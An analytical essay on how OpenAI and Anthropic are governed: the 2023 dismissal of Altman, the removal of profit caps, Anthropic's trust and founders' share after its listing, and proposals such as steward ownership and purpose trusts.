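The employees had a lot of money at stake. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, describes a deal that would let them sell their shares to outside investors. Buyers began to pull out after the dismissal. When the sale went through in February 2024, it valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. The caps applied to employees as well, but evidently left them with gains large enough to defend. Staff may also have acted out of loyalty to Altman or anger at a decision that nobody had explained to them.

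Microsoft's power came from being OpenAI's main supplier of computing power. Altman had once said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. The board could dismiss a chief executive, but it could not replace Microsoft and almost the entire staff.

The directors may still have served the mission by giving in. Weiss explains why with the example of a product that would bring society a benefit of 5 if released as it is and 15 if the company first added a safety feature. An investor threatens to cut off funding unless the company releases it at once. If the company closes, the benefit is 0. A controller who cares only about the public would accept 5, although 15 was possible without the threat. OpenAI's directors faced a similar choice. If they had held out, much of the staff might have continued the same work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit would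 have had control over it.

The directors' aim remains unclear. The Amsterdam post treats the dismissal as an attempt to slow development for safety's sake, but relies on press speculation. The Harvard chapter quotes a former director who said the aim was to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission", but says outsiders may never fully understand what happened.

### Lessons for other mission-led companies

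The Amsterdam post recommends choosing stewards from a wider range of people, such as representatives of employees, customers and humanity. It also recommends lower profit caps and a veto share to stop anyone from abolishing the structure.

In November 2023, an employee representative might have warned the directors how staff would react to the dismissal, but might also have opposed it. Lower caps would have left investors and employees with less to lose. A veto share would not have helped the board then, because its holder has no say over who runs the company, but it would have mattered in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to remove the caps.

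Transform Finance's *What can the OpenAI saga teach us about AOEs?* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion from investors' perspective. In it, Julie Menter, who works to make investors more comfortable with alternative forms of ownership, calls structure "necessary but not sufficient" to protect a mission, because people may be unable to use the power it gives them. She suggests that directors with better public relations skills might have done better, and says the board did not resemble the humanity it was meant to serve. She also thinks government regulation will be needed. Her claim that OpenAI's structure held up under pressure is too generous, because although the nonprofit kept its legal control, most of the directors who had used it lost their seats.

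The Harvard chapter offers a more developed theory. Its term "amoral drift" comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it for the tendency of listed companies to give up their social commitments. For example, a bidder might offer a high price for a clean company, planning to raise profits by polluting. A small shareholder who dislikes the plan may still sell, because one person's shares will hardly affect the result. Directors who fear such a bid may let the company pollute first, to raise the share price and keep their jobs. Some directors also believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law requires them to maximise profit.

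OpenAI's board gave way to people the chapter calls "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who hold large stakes and whom the company cannot do without. The company had no scattered shareholders and faced no takeover bid. A salaried employee ordinarily has reasons to prefer a stable employer to a risky one, but shares that could make that employee a millionaire are a reason to favour risk. The chapter argues that AI companies protected their boards against shareholders while giving shareholders' motives to the people with the most power over the company.

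One remedy the chapter considers is to give employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if accidents happen. But safety is hard to measure, and such schemes usually run for about three years, while some dangers may take much longer to appear. A company could also pay staff in cash raised through special loans. The company would not have to repay some of these loans if it met its social goals, and others would turn into shares if it abandoned its mission. The chapter acknowledges that few investors would buy such debt on the scale AI developers need. It barely discusses whether much lower caps on employees' shares would have weakened their motive to resist the board.

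### Why OpenAI removed the cap

By late 2024, OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion in a round conditional, according to reports cited by Weiss, on its changing its structure and removing the profit cap within two years. Investors in the last two rounds could reportedly reclaim $26.6 billion, according to *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* (Obsolete, 2025), by the journalist Garrison Lovely.

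Altman gave his reasons in a May 2025 letter (OpenAI, 2025). He wrote that the company needed hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually need trillions. He said the capped-profit structure had made sense when a single company seemed likely to dominate artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Now that there were many strong competitors, he preferred "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". He also told Fortune (2025) that better access to capital would make mergers and acquisitions easier.

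Lovely finds the argument about competition unconvincing. If competition made enormous profits unlikely, investors would never reach their caps and would have no reason to want them removed. This objection is strong for investors whose caps were 100 times their investment, but weaker for later investors, who could reach their single-digit caps at much lower profits. Altman's complaint about complexity also has some basis. Levine (2025) points out in *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal* that different investors were entitled to different parts of OpenAI's future profits. That makes stakes hard to price and awkward to use as payment for another company.

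OpenAI's profit caps ended with the conversion it completed in October 2025, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* (2025). Investors, employees and the nonprofit have all held ordinary shares since then. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake worth about $130 billion and a right to more shares if the company reached a certain valuation, according to Taylor's *Built to benefit everyone* (2025).

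Critics objected to the new incentives and to the price. A column in Advisor Perspectives (2025) argued that investor pressure would now push OpenAI to release systems faster and with less care. Lovely pointed out that if OpenAI earned trillions from AGI, it would have no legal duty to share them beyond its taxes and the nonprofit's stake. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cites the financial columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the old caps allowed payouts of about $272 billion in total. Everything above that would have gone to the nonprofit.

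A simplified calculation shows what the nonprofit gave up. Suppose it now holds a quarter of the shares, and that under the old rules it received nothing until the other holders had received their $272 billion. If OpenAI pays out $200 billion over its lifetime, the nonprofit gets $50 billion instead of nothing. If OpenAI pays out $2 trillion, the nonprofit gets $500 billion instead of about $1.73 trillion. The nonprofit gets the same amount under both arrangements if the total payout is about $363 billion. It therefore does better under the new arrangement if OpenAI is only moderately successful, and much worse if OpenAI earns the extraordinary profits for which the cap was designed. In OpenAI's favour, however, it might never have raised enough money to earn such profits with the caps in place, which this comparison ignores.

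### Whether other AI companies should use profit caps

Weiss uses the term "aligned structuring" for arrangements of control and profit rights intended to put the public ahead of profit, and he includes both OpenAI's capped-profit company and Anthropic's trust. He judges these arrangements by whether they improve a company's decisions without the company losing too much money and talent. He takes no position on OpenAI's restructuring, but calls the general idea "very fragile" and sees no basis for making it a standard for public policy.

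His argument about cost is based on how start-ups raise money. Most start-ups fail, so venture capital funds rely on enormous gains from a few successes to cover their other losses, and a cap limits those gains. Start-ups also can't match the salaries at large technology companies, so they attract skilled staff with shares that may become very valuable. OpenAI's founders were famous enough for investors and staff to accept unusual terms, but most founders are not. Even OpenAI lost much of its bargaining power as it needed more money.

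Weiss observes that the investors' demands in 2024 are also evidence against the old complaint that OpenAI's caps were too high to matter. At least some investors expected to reach the caps or worried that they might. Yet by then OpenAI had raised more than $13 billion in commitments from Microsoft alone under the capped structure, so the caps did not prevent it from becoming a leading developer.

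Weiss also counts slower AI development as a harm to society because it would delay useful products. People who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe may see some delay as a benefit. Either way, he advises regulators to look past a company's formal structure and identify the people and firms it cannot operate without, and how they make money from it.

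## Who appoints the directors and who can undo the arrangement

OpenAI has removed its profit caps, so neither it nor Anthropic now limits what investors can earn. Each relies instead on a body set up to guard the mission, OpenAI's Foundation or Anthropic's trust, which chooses most or all of the directors. This protects the mission only while nobody can replace that body or take away its power. The table compares both companies with a steward-owned company that has a veto share.

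| | OpenAI since October 2025 | Anthropic since its listing | Steward-owned company with a veto share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints directors | The Foundation appoints all of them | The trust appoints four of seven; the founders' votes normally decide the other three | The stewards |
| Who removes directors | The Foundation | The trust removes its own four, with a check on one of them | The stewards |
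| Who profits | All shareholders, without limit; the Foundation holds 26% | All holders of ordinary shares, without limit; the trust gets nothing | Investors up to a limit; the rest stays in the company or goes to charity |
| Who can abolish the structure | The Foundation, under the attorneys general's supervision | Several parties together, under the charter and the trust agreement | Nobody without the veto holder's consent |

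### OpenAI's Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company, a right that OpenAI confirmed in its memorandum with California's attorney general. This right is separate from its shareholder votes. The Foundation owns 26% of the company, Stokel-Walker reports, so with ordinary votes alone it would lose any election in which the other shareholders united against it.

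Unlike stewards, the Foundation has a large right to profit. Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, presents this as an advantage, because the Foundation can give away more as the company succeeds. It has initially promised $25 billion for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. The directors cannot keep this money, but they have a charitable reason to want a high share price. At the October 2025 valuation, a safety decision that cut OpenAI's value by 10% would have cost the Foundation about $13 billion. Ellen Aprill, the tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that because many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

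Investors cannot dismiss the Foundation's directors. They could not do so before the restructuring either, yet the nonprofit agreed to give up the caps on investors' returns when the company needed their money.

### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Anthropic's trustees gained their power over the board in stages, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). They now choose four of the seven directors. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

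In October 2026 the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was empty. The founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a Texas legal scholar, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

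Trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to the prospectus cited in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The holder of a veto share also lacks that authority, but trustees, unlike that holder, can change the company's course by changing its directors.

The November 2026 listing added a second centre of power. Just before selling shares to the public, Anthropic was to issue a single Class F share to a company owned by its seven co-founders. This share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters but no right to profit. The Class A shares that the public can buy have one vote each, but together they never have more than 49.9% of the votes, however many Anthropic issues. Amazon and Google mainly hold Class N shares, which have the same financial rights as Class A shares but almost no votes.

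Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the founders' share follows the split among Class A holders if most of the founders cannot agree on a vote. The founders' share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

Under the charter in force in early October, holders of voting preferred shares elected one director and common shareholders elected two, according to the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The founders' votes now normally decide all three seats, so investors have lost a board seat.

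The trust's majority of four seats out of seven is also less secure than it appears. One of its four directors is a "designated" director, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage. The board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's nominee for this seat, or the trust's removal of this director without alleged misconduct, and pass the decision to a vote of employees. Anthropic gives employees other than the co-founders a special class of shares for votes on limited matters, which Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described in September as tie-breaker votes.

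The founders' votes decide three seats and the trust freely fills three, so the designated director can decide a divided board. One of the trust's directors resigned in May 2026 and the trust had not replaced him by late October, which left three directors on each side. Under the charter that loops describes, the chief executive broke ties. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of the founders, sits on the nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations but exempts companies that another party controls.

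Selling Anthropic through a merger would normally require approval from the board, where the trust picks the majority, and from the shareholders, where the founders hold a majority of the votes. Steward ownership similarly requires the stewards and a veto holder to agree, but stewards receive nothing from a sale. Anthropic's founders would gain from one because they also own about 240 million Class A shares each. Going by Lichtenberg's figures, their combined stake is roughly a tenth of the company, or $150 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that investors expected before the listing. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would still leave them with about $30 billion. Anthropic has also put about 5% of the company into its own Public Benefit Fund.

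### Whether shareholders can end Anthropic's trust

Before the listing, investors could apparently undo the arrangement. AI Lab Watch complained in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust on terms that Anthropic had not published. In June, Gioino (2026) reported in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust and remove the directors it had appointed.

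loops found no such power in the charter of early October. That charter allowed the trust's share to become ordinary stock, but only if the trust itself agreed, along with supermajorities of several classes of shareholders. loops inferred that any way to dissolve the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published at that point.

The founders' new share may have made it much harder for investors to end the trust. If doing so takes two-thirds of all votes, outside investors, who have at most 49.9%, would need the founders' support even if they all agreed. If the rule instead counts two-thirds of the Class A shares alone, the founders probably own too few to block the change, and investors could still act without them. Stokel-Walker, writing on the first day of trading, reports that any change to the structure needs substantial agreement from several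 parties, which suggests that the first rule applies.

The founders' position is stronger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The vote on the designated director is one way they could do so. The power to undo the arrangement was initially meant for investors, but it may now belong mainly to the people who set up the trust.

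Once the founders' share is gone, Anthropic's board will split into three groups of directors who serve three-year terms, which slows hostile takeovers. The trust's share of the board does not expire, so even a buyer who owned every Class A share could elect only three of seven directors. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that stage, although he thinks it looks like a body for good governance in general and not for AI safety.

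The prospectus also covers the possibility that the trust's share disappears or passes to someone with no commitment to the mission. KSL reports that directors would then still have to follow the public benefit provisions. Those provisions would offer little protection if they require no more than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation.

### The Ben & Jerry's argument for an exit

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, think investors should be able to end such arrangements. Gioino describes their paper, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, and interviewed Fried about it.

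The main example is the independent board at Ben & Jerry's, whose members chose their own successors and could override Unilever on the brand's social mission. In 2021 the board announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several US states sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings. Unilever lost more than $20 billion in market value over the following months. In 2022 Unilever overrode the board and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the territories Israel controls.

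Ben & Jerry's directors had cost investors a great deal and brought about the result they wanted to prevent. Fried and Reiter call this double failure the "Ben & Jerry's risk" and see it again in OpenAI's failed dismissal of Sam Altman, after which prominent safety researchers left the company. Fried doubts that OpenAI's restructuring solved the problem. He told Gioino that the company's directors are hardly more constrained now than in 2023, and that an arrangement has to work for decades, including under successors less agreeable than the present board.

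Fried thinks Anthropic's structure is better because investors could remove the guardians. He expects the guardians to use their power to push the company in a certain direction, but to back off if investors strongly objected. He concedes that this is untested and that even a well-designed trust can slow a fast-moving business by adding another group whose agreement managers need.

The Ben & Jerry's case is weaker evidence than it looks. Ice cream was a small part of Unilever's business, and a fall in the whole group's market value over several months can have many causes. Fried also says the directors "could do whatever they wanted", but Unilever overruled them within about a year. Ben Cohen's account of the same dispute suggests the board had too little power.

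Advocates of steward ownership want to remove the exit that Fried values. If stewards had held the votes in Ben & Jerry's and a foundation had held a veto share, Unilever could not have reversed the company's decision about Israel. Whether that would have been good depends on whether the decision was good, since steward ownership would have protected a foolish decision as well as a wise one.

Giving investors the power to end a trust is risky because they feel the cost of its directors' decisions more directly than the benefit to the public. Suppose the directors delay an AI model, which costs shareholders $40 billion. If the delay removes a 1% chance of a disaster that would do $10 trillion of damage, its expected benefit to society is $100 billion. If the model was harmless, the delay achieves nothing. Shareholders lose $40 billion either way, so they have the same financial reason to end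 the trust. A pension fund with investments across the whole economy would also suffer from the disaster and might accept a delay that reduced the risk, but someone who owned only the AI company's shares would have little reason to.

### When control without shareholders works

Fried and Reiter count only three for-profit companies that have ever had guardians able to override investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their count is narrow, because European foundations such as Novo Nordisk's have outvoted outside investors for decades. The law professors Cathy Hwang and Dorothy Lund take a wider view in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (2025), grouping Anthropic with Carlsberg, IKEA, Rolex and the Guardian newspaper and asking why businesses under nonprofit control do so well.

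Managers who do not own a business may run it for their own benefit, and economists call the resulting losses agency costs. Shareholders limit these costs by watching managers and voting out directors. A nonprofit has no shareholders to do this, so standard theory predicts that businesses under nonprofit control will do badly.

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann offered the leading explanation for nonprofits in 1980. Patients in an emergency cannot easily judge a hospital or shop around, so they may trust one more if no owner profits from cutting corners. Hwang and Lund accept that this "contract failure" explains some nonprofits, but point out that it does not explain nonprofit control of companies selling beer or sofas, which anyone can judge. They propose that a shared purpose can serve some of the functions of shareholders by guiding managers, motivating employees and giving people with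 a stake in the organisation something to enforce. Nonprofit control may also make a business more stable. Their practical recommendations begin with the need for an authentic and specific purpose.

AI developers fit the older theory better than breweries do, because customers cannot easily check whether a model is safe. They fit the newer theory less well. Anthropic's purpose, "the long-term benefit of humanity", is so vague that two sincere directors could cite it for and against releasing the same model. Hwang and Lund also wrote before Anthropic's listing, when the founders did not yet have a majority of general votes.

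The dispute over exits therefore depends on whether one trusts investors or stewards more when oversight is weak. Fried and Reiter must assume that investors will keep guardians who serve the mission at a high cost and remove only those who fail it. Advocates of steward ownership must assume that purpose will keep stewards honest and competent when no investor can dismiss them, and that investors will provide enough money on those terms. The record of foundation-owned companies gives some support to the advocates' first assumption but little to their second.

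### Three proposals for who should hold the votes

Marjorie Kelly proposes "mission shares" that a team of stewards would hold. These shares could carry extra votes, like the founders' shares at some technology companies. If each mission share has ten votes and every other share has one, the stewards can outvote the other shareholders by owning more than one-eleventh of all shares, or about 9.1%. Out of 100 shares, ten mission shares give the stewards 100 votes against 90, while nine give them 90 against 91.

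Stewards can lose such a majority when the company issues new shares or when they give their own away. With ten votes a share, stewards who hold 100 of 1,000 shares have 1,000 votes against 900. If the company then sells 200 new ordinary shares, the others have 1,100 votes and the stewards lose control without selling any shares. Anthropic's founders own about a tenth of the company, so ten votes a share would give them a narrow majority today, but after giving away 80% of their shares they would have only about 17% of the votes. Their Class F share avoids this by fixing their votes at 50.1%, whatever they own. Mission shares could work in the same way.

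The main objection to Kelly's proposal is that if the stewards choose their own successors, nobody can easily replace a team that fails. Steen Thomsen raises the same objection about foundations.

The writer Elle Griffin would give control to employees. They know more than any outside trustee about what a company is building, and managers cannot easily replace all of them at once. But employees of AI start-ups usually own shares in their company, and OpenAI's staff used their power in 2023 to defeat the board that was supposed to protect the mission. Employee control would be safer if votes were separate from financial interests. Anthropic's special employee shares carry no right to profit, but the employees who vote them may also own ordinary shares and so still have a financial interest in how they vote.

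In August 2026 the socialist magazine Jacobin published an argument for purpose trusts. Since such a trust has no named beneficiaries, nobody can demand that the trustees pay out more profit or sell to the highest bidder. For the same reason, nobody has a personal claim to sue over if the trustees neglect the purpose. This is the main objection to purpose trusts, and a trust agreement can answer it only by giving someone else the power to enforce the purpose. Investors may use that power to protect their returns. A public official such as an attorney general would not have that motive, but would need access to the company and enough expertise to judge its decisions about safety.
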